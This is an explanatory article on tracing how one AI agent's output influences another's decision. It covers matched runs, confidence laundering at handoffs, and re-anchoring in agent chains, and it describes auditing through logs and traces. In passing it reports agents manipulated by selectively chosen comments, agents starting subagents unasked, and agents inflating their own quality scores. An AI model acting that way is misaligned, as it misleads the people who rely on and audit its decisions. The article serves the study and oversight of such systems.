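# Tracing upstream influence on AI agents' decisions: what confidence scores hide and what logs and audits can recover

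## How does one AI agent's decision come to depend on another's?

An AI agent is a language model that has a role and can read material, use tools and pass results on. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task. They may work in a pipeline, a fixed order in which each agent starts from the previous one's output. Alternatively, a lead agent may divide the work among the others and collect their answers. Either way, the final decision rests partly on text that other agents wrote. Upstream influence is the difference that this text, or the material behind it, makes to the decision. People who act on the decision have reason to ask how large that difference is and where it came from, since a decision can be confident and well argued without showing either.

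Most businesses don't yet use teams of agents. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed 501 senior people at US organisations that were at least piloting agents, and found that 15% had scaled, orchestrated multi-agent systems. The share among all firms must be lower. But a person who gives a job to one agent may still get back the work of several, because some agents start others without being asked. In the tests for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed large collections of files under prompts that neither asked for helpers nor forbade them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 passed work to subagents, which are further agents that it started itself, in 61 of 100 runs. Anthropic's Fable did so in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and the agents in the Codex and Gemini command-line tools never did.

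Some of that work is easy to check, but most office decisions have no equivalent of a proof checker. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of agents had completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. The proof checker Lean could test every line, whichever agent had written it.

### A supplier's contract

Suppose a retailer uses three AI agents to decide whether to renew a supplier's contract. A Reader agent reads customer comments on the supplier's goods and takes notes, and an Analyst agent summarizes them. A Decider agent receives the summary and the contract file, which holds prices and delivery records, and answers "renew" or "do not renew" with a confidence between 0 and 1. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, define an agent as upstream of another if its output can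 reach the other, directly or through further agents. The Reader and the Analyst are therefore upstream of the Decider, and the Decider is downstream of them.

Suppose the retailer runs the pipeline 100 times with the comments and 100 times without them, changing nothing else. The numbers below are invented.

| | With the comments | Without the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| "Do not renew" | 60 | 40 |
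| "Renew" | 40 | 60 |
| Decider's mean confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The Decider receives the Analyst's summary instead of the comments themselves. This summary is a handoff, the result that one agent passes to the next as a starting point. A language model bases its answer on everything in its context window, the text it can process at once, and the Decider's context window contains both the summary and the contract file. If the Analyst calls the complaints "persistent" rather than "scattered", the Decider gets a different input, even when both words describe the same comments.

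Agents usually condense information when they hand it to another agent, and often that is the purpose of the handoff. Anthropic describes its own multi-agent research system, in which subagents each explore part of a question in a separate context window and then condense their findings for a lead agent. The lead agent works from these condensed findings and does not see what the subagents left out.

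An agent can pass on a confidence score along with its message, and the next agent's decision can depend on both. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system, MASCAL, whose downstream agents are trained to use the confidence that upstream agents report. When the researchers replaced that score with random values, the downstream agents made worse decisions. When they marked it as unavailable, the agents relied on the content of the message and kept their accuracy. Both changes made the downstream agents' own confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. Because MASCAL's agents were trained to use the score, the experiment is weak evidence of how much an ordinary agent would rely on it.

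### Influence as a difference between runs

More exactly, upstream influence is the difference between what an agent decides with a given upstream input and what it would have decided without it. Nobody can observe both halves of that difference in a single run. The usual stand-in is a matched run, which differs from the original in one input and in nothing else. For the supplier, the influence of the comments on the Decider is the share of "do not renew" with them minus the share without them:

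0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

Estimating such a figure takes many runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and two runs on identical input can end differently. Even 100 runs on each side leave a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the true influence could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 points. The figure also shows only the net effect, since the comments may have pushed some runs towards "renew" and a larger number away from it. It doesn't show which of the 60 refusals would otherwise have been renewals.

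Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured influence this way on a real political question. They took 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials and had chains of three agents judge whether voters should remove each official. Every agent had the same official evidence, drawn from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. In some runs the first agent also saw ten real comments from the social network Threads, a set that leaned heavily towards recall. Each agent gave its stance on a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for it). Across the matched cases, the comments moved the first agent's average stance by +0.171, from −0.18 to −0.01. That shift is about half a step on the underlying seven-point scale, and it removed nearly all of the models' initial lean against recall.

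The same experiment shows why the choice of comparison matters. Hsu and colleagues also recorded each model's evidence-only judgement, the stance it takes from the case evidence with no message from another agent. For the Decider, that would be its answer from the contract file alone. In a matched run without the comments, the Reader and the Analyst still pass messages on, and these may change the Decider's answer by themselves. The order of the three models in the chain seemed to matter when Hsu and colleagues measured shifts from the evidence-only judgement, but not when they measured from matched chains without the comments. They attributed this difference to the way the chains relay judgements even when nobody has injected anything. Anyone who reports an influence therefore has to report what they compared it with.

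### Support, error and attack

Suppose that most of the comments complain about packaging, and that the retailer chose the packaging. The comments still moved the Decider by 20 points, but they are no reason to drop the supplier. Evidential support is whether an input justifies a conclusion, and a person can judge it by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the run. Influence depends on what the agent would otherwise have done, which neither text contains. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes influence from support because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Conversely, a delivery record full of late shipments might amply justify "do not renew" but make no difference, because the Decider would have refused over the price anyway.

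An agent can follow another agent's wrong message even when it has the right evidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) looks at single handoffs in which the receiving agent had enough evidence to correct a wrong message. The receiver cited the correct evidence in its written reasoning but still adopted the sender's wrong conclusion.

In that case influence caused an error, but pipeline designers often want one agent to influence another. If the supplier's goods really are getting worse, the comments moved the Decider the right way. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on difficult multiple-choice questions, showing it four peers' answers and varying how many were correct. The model's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

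It is harder to say whether influence does more good than harm overall. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, models adopted right answers from their peers at a higher rate than wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports the opposite, finding that unanimously wrong peers moved models off right answers much more strongly than unanimously right peers moved them off wrong ones. The two papers use different measures. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* counts helpful changes only among models that had at least one correct peer, while *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* measures both kinds of change from a shared baseline of mixed peers. The balance probably depends on who the peers are. Some questions, such as whether voters should recall an official, have no agreed right answer, so a change can't be classed as helpful or harmful, though the shift of +0.171 can still be measured.

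Accidental errors can also influence agents' decisions. Mazhar and colleagues give the example of a program that misreads the merged header cells of a financial table, so that later agents compute growth rates from the wrong columns. The misread table still looks well formed. To study such accidents, they deliberately introduced faults such as swapped columns, scanning noise and blurred images, and compared 614 pairs of clean and faulty runs. In 40.3% of the pairs, the agents departed from their normal course but still reached the right answer. In 15.3%, they kept roughly to their normal course but reached a wrong answer.

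Even when someone intends to manipulate an agent, the text it reads may contain no trace of that intent. The Threads comments in the Taiwanese experiment were genuine posts, and the manipulation consisted of selecting ten with a chosen lean and showing them to an agent. For the supplier, the 20 points would be the same whether disappointed customers had written the comments or a rival had paid for them.

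### Logs, traces and audits

Software that runs agents commonly keeps a log, a file of timestamped events. A trace is the ordered record of the events in one run. In the supplier example, it would contain the comments that the Reader opened, the notes it passed on, the Analyst's summary and the Decider's answer. In an audit, someone, often from outside the team that built the system, later examines the records to establish what happened and who is responsible. An audit trail is a lasting record kept for that purpose. Auditors may link the entries into a provenance graph, which connects each output to the inputs and steps it came from, or rerun the system with an input missing. A log alone can't establish influence because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it records that an agent produced a message but not whether the outcome would have been different without it. A refusal caused by the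 comments may leave the same trace as one that would have happened anyway.

### Four kinds of confidence

The runs also produce the Decider's confidence. Confidence is any number meant to express how sure a model is of its own output, and researchers usually get it in one of four ways.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for it, as the retailer does with the Decider. This suits agents built on closed commercial models because it requires only the model's text and almost no extra computation. But Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that stated numbers tend to be high and round. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) report that a small Llama model from Meta stated an average confidence of 98.8% on school mathematics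 problems but got 65.1% of the answers right. Stated confidence typically exceeds accuracy, though the size of this gap is not typical because larger models do better at such problems.

A model's confidence in an answer can be calculated from its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score low just because they have more tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) therefore uses the geometric mean. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684 and its cube root, the confidence, is 0.88. One run is enough if the company behind the model discloses the probabilities.

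Measuring agreement between repeated samples doesn't require such access. The researcher asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence score, so nine refusals out of ten give 0.9. This takes ten runs, when a single run would have produced a decision. Hobelsberger and colleagues add that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will score high.

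Counting answers works badly for free text, because "do not renew" and "let the contract lapse" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy therefore first groups the samples into clusters by meaning. Each cluster k gets a probability p(k), and the entropy is the sum of −p(k) × ln p(k) over all clusters. It is zero when every sample means the same thing and grows as the meanings become more varied. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts the entropy into a confidence score that equals 1 at zero entropy and falls smoothly towards 0 as entropy rises.

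The retailer could apply the last two measures to the whole pipeline, with each run as one sample. The most common answer has a share of 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67, both with and without the comments. Yet removing the comments changes the majority answer from dropping the supplier to keeping it.

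## Why does a confidence score not show where a view came from?

The supplier's pipeline gets the same agreement score and entropy with and without the comments because both measures depend only on how the answers split, not on which answer has the majority. Asking the Decider for its confidence, or calculating it from token probabilities, does not solve this, because all four kinds of confidence describe a model's output given everything in its context. Influence is the difference in output between two contexts, so no score from a single context can determine it.

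### One score, many explanations

The problem is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. On this scale, the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose the Decider starts undecided, and the contract file and the Analyst's summary each add some log-odds in favour of "do not renew".

| Contract file | Analyst's summary | Total | Confidence | Confidence without the summary |
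|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4.4 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The Decider reports 0.90, or log-odds of about 2.2, in all three cases. When the contract file contributed the full 2.2, the summary had no effect. When the file contributed nothing, the summary accounted for the whole score. When the file contributed 4.4, the summary lowered the Decider's confidence from near certainty to 0.90. A person who sees only the 0.90 can work out the total but not the two contributions, because infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 2.2.

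Language models may not add up evidence this neatly, but the argument doesn't depend on addition. We can write the Decider's confidence in "do not renew", given case evidence E and upstream message M, as f(E, M). A single run gives f(E, M). The message's influence on that confidence is f(E, M) − f(E, no message), and nobody has done the run that would give the second term. Sampling the same prompt a thousand times only estimates the first term more precisely.

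Better calibration would not help either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are right. An agent can meet that standard by copying a source that is right 90% of the time, or by ignoring the source and doing equally well on its own. Nobody can check calibration on questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether to recall an official.

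Confidence scores could still correlate with where a view came from. If agents that had followed an upstream message usually reported 0.7 and other agents usually reported 0.9, the score would help an auditor guess which agents had followed one. Only experiments can show whether such a pattern exists.

Experiments show that a confidence score depends on more than the reasoning behind an answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes a test in which researchers placed a model's partial solution to a problem in different contexts and asked the model how confident it was. On average, the model gave the same reasoning a lower score in the plain context than in contexts with additional material. A high score may therefore partly reflect text that has no part in the reasoning.

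Comparing an agent's confidence scores before and after it reads a message comes closer to measuring influence, but it can still mislead because each score applies to whichever answer the agent gives at the time. If the Decider goes from "renew" at 0.9 to "do not renew" at 0.9, the score stays the same, although the implied probability of "do not renew" has risen from 0.1 to 0.9. A fall in confidence also doesn't mean that the agent resisted. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, models' confidence fell further when their peers were unanimous than when they were divided, even though unanimous peers changed more answers. How firmly the peers spoke also mattered, with confidence falling about nine times as far when no peer committed to an answer as when six did.

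### How a handoff hides doubt

Even the upstream agent's confidence often does not reach the next agent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. It assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. If it always submits the most probable query, the search tool receives the same text in both cases, although the agent was nearly certain in the first and close to indifferent in the second.

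Entropy measures the loss. It is 0.23 for the near-certain agent and 1.10 for the indifferent one, which is almost the maximum for three options. The submitted query has an entropy of zero because only one option remains. Shi and colleagues call this loss interface collapse. The interface is the format in which one component passes its work to the next, such as a search query, a form with fixed fields or a written answer. Many different internal states can produce the same output in that format.

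The next agent can estimate how risky the query looks, but it cannot work out the earlier agent's doubt from the query alone. Any estimate based only on the query must be the same for the near-certain agent and the indifferent one. Shi and colleagues accept that such estimates are useful, since the next agent may notice that the search results are thin or contradict each other. But it is then judging the results, and a lucky choice among three queries can bring back good results.

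Someone with access to the upstream agent might learn more by rerunning it. If the agent chose its queries at random in proportion to their probabilities, the indifferent agent would pick a different query in almost two-thirds of the reruns. If it always chose the most probable query, it would pick the same one every time. The handoff doesn't contain the missing information in either case.

A shaky upstream decision can then become a clean-looking result that downstream agents trust too much, which Shi and colleagues call confidence laundering. In one of their illustrations, an agent has to find where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results mention two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent settles on Zimmer and tells the next agent that he composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The message is fluent and doesn't mention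 Howard, so the next agent has no obvious reason to ask which composer the question meant.

A small calculation shows what this can do to the Decider. Suppose that the Analyst is 70% sure that the complaints about the supplier are persistent. If they are, "do not renew" has a 0.9 chance of being the right decision, and if they are not, the chance is 0.3. A Decider that reads only the word "persistent" will report 0.9. If it also knew how unsure the Analyst was, it should report

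0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

The risk of a mistake is 28%, but it looks like 10%.

*Lost in Communication* measures this loss in a system where a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator, the agent in charge, relays the reply. The researchers applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three open-weight models on tasks that included recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty was only weakly correlated, even when the researchers kept the content of the relayed reply fixed. This makes sense if an orchestrator can be very sure of what the subagent wrote without knowing how sure the subagent was.

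How much of the uncertainty is passed on depends on what the handoff contains. Shi and colleagues tested this with a small open model, Qwen-1.5B, and questions from HotpotQA, most of which require facts from more than one source. Twenty times for each question, the model wrote a web search query, read the results and gave an answer. The researchers labeled each question as high or low in uncertainty by the semantic entropy of its 20 answers. A downstream component then tried to predict the label from one of four kinds of handoff.

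| What the handoff contained | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and data from the model's hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a high-uncertainty question, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding a score to the answer improved AUROC only a little, and a written description improved it considerably more. The hidden state, the numbers a model computes internally to produce the next token, gave the best results. Using it requires access to the upstream model's internals and a downstream model that can use the data, which rules out many systems built on closed commercial models.

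The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Shi and colleagues rated uncertainty as high for about 79% of a sample of 600 questions. If the proportion was similar in the handoff test, a predictor that always answered "high" would have done about as well as the one given the written description. The same sample shows that a downstream agent can't infer the uncertainty from a question's difficulty, since uncertainty was high for 78% of the questions that HotpotQA labels easy, 82% of medium ones and 77% of hard ones. These results all come from one small model, which the researchers chose because it is unsure often enough to study.

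They also found that, in every model they tested, agents that received a signal of upstream uncertainty were less overconfident than agents that received none. Similarly, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* reports that agents solving a maze together did better when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged only their chosen actions. This advantage could disappear if the probabilities were biased, but correcting the bias improved the decisions again. Passing on a badly calibrated score may therefore be no better than passing on no score.

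### Lost doubt and missing origin

A better handoff between agents can pass on uncertainty that would otherwise be lost, but it doesn't show where a view came from. Suppose the Analyst gives the Decider its exact probabilities for calling the complaints "persistent" (0.36), "scattered" (0.34) or "seasonal" (0.30). These numbers show that the three words were almost equally likely, but not whether the Analyst had notes on four comments or four hundred, or who wrote them.

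A summary can also omit the origin of a view while reporting the Analyst's confidence accurately. Suppose a rival company pays for fifty complaints that all describe the same defect. The Analyst may be 95% sure that the complaints are persistent and say so in its summary. The Decider can then use the 0.95 exactly as Shi and colleagues would recommend, but it cannot tell from that number that a single company was behind all fifty complaints.

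A label such as "from customer comments" would show the Decider where a view came from but not how unsure the Analyst was. An engineer who wants the Decider to have both has to include both in the handoff.

*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes a method that relies only on uncertainty. It represents a run as a graph in which each output is a point, with arrows from earlier outputs to the later ones that had them in context. It then estimates the probability that each output is wrong, taking into account the uncertainty of the material upstream. In the supplier example, such a method aims to replace the apparent 10% risk with the 28%. It works during a single run, without retraining the models or repeating the task, so an operator could watch for problems as they develop.

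A 28% risk could come from an unsure Analyst, a careless Reader or a contract file with missing pages. In *PropUQ-MAS*, the information about origin is in the arrows, which an engineer must have before the calculation starts. The final probability does not contain them.

### When three reports are one

A missing origin is especially costly when several reports agree. Suppose that three agents each tell the Decider that the supplier's goods are getting worse, with a confidence of 0.8. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If the agents worked from independent evidence and the Decider had no view beforehand, it should multiply the odds:

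4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and 64 / 65 = 0.985.

Now suppose that all three agents read the same notes from the Reader and repeated its conclusion. The second and third reports add nothing, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the Decider's confidence should stay at 0.8. The risk of error is then 20% instead of 1.5%, or 13 times as high. If two agents shared the notes and the third had evidence of its own, the Decider's confidence should be 16/17, or 0.94.

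The Decider receives the same three messages and scores in all of these cases. Whether the right confidence is 0.8, 0.94 or 0.985 depends on where the reports came from. Averaging the scores gives 0.8, which is too low if the reports are independent, while multiplying the odds gives 0.985, which is far too high if they are copies.

Reports under different names are not necessarily independent. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, draws on the Islamic study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that passed from one named narrator to another. Hadith scholars paid attention to a "pivot" narrator shared by apparently separate chains, because such chains corroborate each other less than they seem to. Raja applies this caution to AI agents that share an upstream source or belong to the same model family, since models with similar training data may make similar mistakes. A check for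 shared narrators, sources and model families would still miss a commonly accepted error repeated in two separate textbooks.

Agreement among sources can be more persuasive than the confidence of any one of them. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave small open models the outputs of four programs that classify network traffic, and falsified some of them. When only one program was wrong, the models adopted its label in at most 9% of cases, however high its reported confidence. This is good evidence that language models don't simply follow the most confident source. When three of the four programs gave the same wrong label, the models adopted it in about half of the cases, and their accuracy was 13% or lower.

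The lone wrong program still had an influence. The models could abstain, which passed the case to a human analyst. As the program's reported confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.99, the abstention rate of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 1% to 13%. With four honest programs, the same model had classified everything correctly. Zhang describes the effect as paralysis rather than persuasion, but it still changed some decisions from the right answer to no answer. An auditor who looked only for cases in which a model copied the wrong label would have missed this effect.

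Agents can also become more confident by talking to each other, without any new evidence. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. The agents first answered separately. Then, in each of five rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, and revised its probabilities. In one run with a Llama model, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting probability.

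Pokharel and Dantu ran 30 deliberations with each of three models. The probability of the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of the runs with Llama, 27% with OpenAI's gpt-oss and 23% with Qwen. Averaging the agents' opinions could not produce such a rise, because an average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has a hidden "anchor", a belief of its own that keeps pulling it in one direction whatever its neighbour says.

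Some of the rises must be noise. Each run has three starting values and fifteen later ones, so if the numbers fluctuated at random, the highest of the eighteen would be one of the later values in 15 / 18, or 83%, of runs. When Pokharel and Dantu counted any rise above 0.02, all three models exceeded their starting values in about 75% of runs, which is no more than chance would produce. The difference between Llama and the other two models appears only at the stricter threshold. Llama is also the only model for which the anchors clearly helped to predict held-out runs.

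Llama's larger movements also did not make it more accurate. Its groups settled on the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others. A final score of 0.93 would look the same whether the symptoms, the neighbour's messages or an anchor from the model's training had influenced it most.

### What confidence does predict

Confidence does carry some information about mistakes. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o-mini agents debate how to score student essays. One agent, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores, and the other, the Auditor, challenged that argument. A third model, GPT-5-mini, judged the reasoning of both and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious contradictions. The token probabilities of the Constructor's reasoning detected its critical failures with an AUROC of 0.804, which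 would make them a useful warning sign. The AUROC for the Auditor was 0.634.

Keramati and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between supporting a position and criticizing one. But the Auditor is also the downstream agent, so its confidence may also be less informative because it read another agent's work. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that varies which job comes first.

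The judge also rated how well each agent tied its argument to specific material in the essay. This rating is the one most closely related to where a view came from, and it had the weakest correlation with confidence for both agents, at 0.289 for the Constructor and 0.103 for the Auditor. These figures are on the high side because the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the token probabilities and reported the strongest correlations.

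Measures that cover a whole group of agents may do better. *The Value of Variance* combines uncertainty within each agent, between agents and in the final output, and finds that the combination reliably indicates when a debate has ended in a faulty decision. An operator could use it to decide which debates to check, but not to identify which agent introduced the fault.

Confidence may also help predict which agent will influence the others. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, had groups of five agents discuss multiple-choice questions over five rounds. They described each discussion with a standard model of how opinions spread, in which an agent's new belief is a weighted mix of its initial belief, its current belief and its peers' beliefs. The group's final belief is a weighted average of the agents' initial beliefs, and an agent's weight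 in that average is its influence.

An agent's confidence relative to the others was among the strongest predictors of that weight. Together with several other variables, including how much the agent initially agreed with the group, it explained about 70% of the variation in influence. A classifier using these variables predicted whether an agent would be the most influential with 90% accuracy. This is a modest improvement over always predicting "no", which would be right 80% of the time because only one agent in five can be the most influential.

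Agents have good reason to listen to a confident peer. Suppose one of five agents gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while the other four give it 0.2 and give the same wrong answer 0.6. A plain average favours the wrong answer, but a group that follows its most confident member gets the question right. If that member is wrong, however, following it spreads the mistake. Raja cites a 2026 finding by Prakash that when agents can inflate their own quality scores, assigning work by those scores can be worse than assigning it at random.

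Despite Bause and colleagues' result, an auditor can't work out influence from the final score alone. If two agents both start at 0.9, their weighted average is 0.9 whatever the weights. If they start at 0.9 and 0.5 and finish at 0.8, the first agent's weight must be 0.75, but calculating that requires both starting scores as well as the final one, and assumes that nothing else affected the outcome.

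*Not All Flips Are Conformity* found that an agent's confidence beforehand hardly predicts whether it will give way to its peers. Before seeing any peers' answers, agents that later kept their own answer stated an average confidence of 97.4 out of 100. The average was 96.7 for agents that stood by their answer when they reflected alone but then adopted their peers' answer. On a second measure, which did not rely on the agents' own statements, the averages were 88.6 and 85.8. That gap is only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped almost completely.

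High confidence doesn't reliably protect an agent from group pressure. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how clearly a model preferred its own answer, then exposed it to peers who insisted on another. Models with a clearer preference generally resisted more. But under the most aggressive pressure, a Qwen2.5 model with a preference close to the maximum still had a more than 60% chance of complying.

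*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) offers stronger evidence that confidence and influence are related. The researchers gave single models misleading information and asked them to rate their confidence on a scale up to 5. The lower a model's stated confidence, the more likely it was to follow the misleading information. The relationship was statistically clear, and it appeared even in Google's Gemini, which gave the maximum score 91% of the time.

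However, the relationship depended on the instructions. When the prompt referred to the model's own knowledge, Anthropic's Claude often followed the misleading information with high confidence, which cancelled out the opposite pattern under another prompt. According to the paper, the scores varied more with the wording of the instructions than with what the models knew. An auditor who treated low confidence as a sign of influence would therefore need to know how the prompt was worded, and might have to reverse the rule for some prompts.

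Raja tested a system for tracking claims from physics textbooks. The software gave each claim a confidence score based on surface features of the text, such as whether it contained a formula. Raja then deliberately corrupted some of the claims and found that the score was no better than chance at detecting the corruption. It averaged 0.853 for corrupted claims and 0.848 for clean ones. This result is not evidence against confidence, because the score was calculated before the corruption and could not have detected it. Raja acknowledges this and leaves open whether a model's real confidence would have done better.

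No study appears to have directly tested whether a downstream agent's final confidence reveals that an upstream message influenced its decision. Researchers would need matched runs, with and without the message, to find the cases where the message changed the decision. They could then check whether the agent's score in the run with the message separated those cases from the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the score was useless for this purpose. A high AUROC would let an auditor use the score to pick out decisions for closer review, at least for that model, prompt and task. The auditor would still have to find out whether the influence came from the Analyst's wording, the Reader's selection or the comments themselves.

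## How far does an influence travel through a group of agents?

In the supplier's pipeline, the customer comments reach the Decider only through the Reader and the Analyst. Either agent could weaken, preserve or strengthen their influence. To measure such changes in their Taiwanese recall experiment, Hsu and colleagues recorded the stances of all three agents in each chain and compared them with those in a matched run where no agent saw the ten Threads comments.

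The chains used three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six chains used each model once, one chain for each possible order, and three used a single model throughout. The second and third agents received the official evidence and the previous agent's stance, confidence and written reason, but no sign that any comments existed.

| Comments shown to the first agent | Shift at agent 1 | Shift at agent 2 | Shift at agent 3 |
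|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for recall | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 |
| Mostly against recall | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 |

The comments for recall lost 54% of their effect over two handoffs, leaving an average increase of about a quarter of a step on the seven-point scale. The comments against recall had a weaker effect, which could have been chance at the first agent but was statistically significant across the two later ones.

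The amount of influence that entered the chain depended on which model read the comments. Claude moved by +0.28, GPT by +0.17 and Gemini by +0.07. The fourfold difference between Claude and Gemini is uncertain, because Gemini's shift was too small to distinguish from zero. Ten extreme comments moved the first agent about twice as far as ten mild ones, but fifty comments moved it less than ten did.

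In another set of runs, every agent saw the comments. The later agents' stances were 0.032 higher than when only the first agent saw them, which raised their average shift from about 0.09 to 0.12. They still moved less than the first agent had.

### Why the influence fades

Hsu and colleagues attribute the fading to re-anchoring, in which a receiver moves part of the way back from the stance in the message to its own evidence-only judgement. They examined 576 handoffs in the chains where only the first agent saw the comments, and in 366 of them the incoming stance differed from the receiver's evidence-only judgement. The receiver moved away from the incoming stance in 42% of those 366 handoffs, and in 22% it returned all the way to its own judgement. On average, it moved 24% of the way back.

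Suppose −1 means dropping the supplier and +1 means renewing the contract. The Analyst's message has a stance of −0.8, and the Decider would have reached +0.2 from the contract file alone. If the Decider recovers 24% of the distance from −0.8 to +0.2, it ends at −0.56 and still drops the supplier.

Receivers made larger corrections when the two stances were further apart, averaging 0.128 for a gap of one step and 0.222 for a gap of three steps or more. But the correction grew more slowly than the gap, so an extreme message still left the receiver further from its own reading of the evidence. Receivers also adopted the stance of another copy of their own model more often (76%) than that of a different model (53%). The message did not name the model that wrote it, so perhaps a model is more easily persuaded by reasoning that resembles its own.

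The prompt probably encouraged re-anchoring, because it presented the previous agent's judgement as "for reference only" and instructed the receiver to form its own judgement from the evidence. A pipeline where the Decider is instructed to act on the Analyst's summary might preserve much more of the influence. Hsu and colleagues also did not rule out that receivers were returning to their model's general stance on recalls rather than to the evidence in the case.

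It isn't always better for an influence to fade, because a chain of agents that halves the effect of ten slanted comments might also halve the effect of ten accurate ones.

### What the handoff carries

Hsu and colleagues repeated the runs with shorter handoffs to find out which part of the message carried the influence. They had no matched runs without comments to compare with the shorter handoffs, so they reported drift, the difference between an agent's stance and its evidence-only judgement.

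| What each agent passed on | Average drift of agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |
| Stance and confidence only | +0.021 |

The numbers alone had very little effect on the later agents. Most of the influence came through the written reasons. These could still include a verdict in words, such as "the recall is justified", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an argument from that of its verdict or tone. The reasons rarely repeated a specific claim from the comments, so an auditor could not rely on searching for one.

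An engineer could weaken upstream influence by letting agents pass on only numbers, but this would also remove useful information about uncertainty. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, a written description of uncertainty gave the next component much more information than a score did.

The chain experiment used one political topic, one language, three steps, one random seed and models from 2025. The influence was still clear in the third agent, so the results do not show that a longer chain would remove it.

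### A formula for stubborn opinions

Re-anchoring resembles an older model of human opinion, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people repeatedly average the opinions around them but stay partly attached to the opinion they started with. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the update rule, which for a single agent i is

y_i(t+1) = (1 − θ_i) × Σ_j w_ij × y_j(t) + θ_i × y_i(0).

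Here y_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, w_ij is the weight it gives to agent j's opinion, and θ_i is its stubbornness. Each agent's weights add up to 1. An agent with θ = 1 never changes its opinion, while an agent with θ = 0 simply adopts the weighted average of opinions. If all agents have θ = 0, the rule becomes the simpler DeGroot model.

Suppose the retailer's three agents discuss the contract in rounds. The Decider starts at +0.4 and has a stubbornness of 0.25. It gives equal weight to the Reader, at −0.8, and the Analyst, at −0.4, whose average is −0.6. The Decider's next opinion is

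0.75 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.35.

In a chain where each agent speaks once, we can use each agent's evidence-only judgement as its starting opinion. This judgement is the same in both matched runs, so it cancels when we subtract one run from the other, and the agent passes on a share 1 − θ of the influence it receives. In the Taiwanese chains, the second agent passed on 61% (0.105 / 0.171) and the third 74% (0.078 / 0.105). If every later agent also passed on 74%, a tenth agent would still show a shift of about 0.01, though Hsu and colleagues did not test chains that long.

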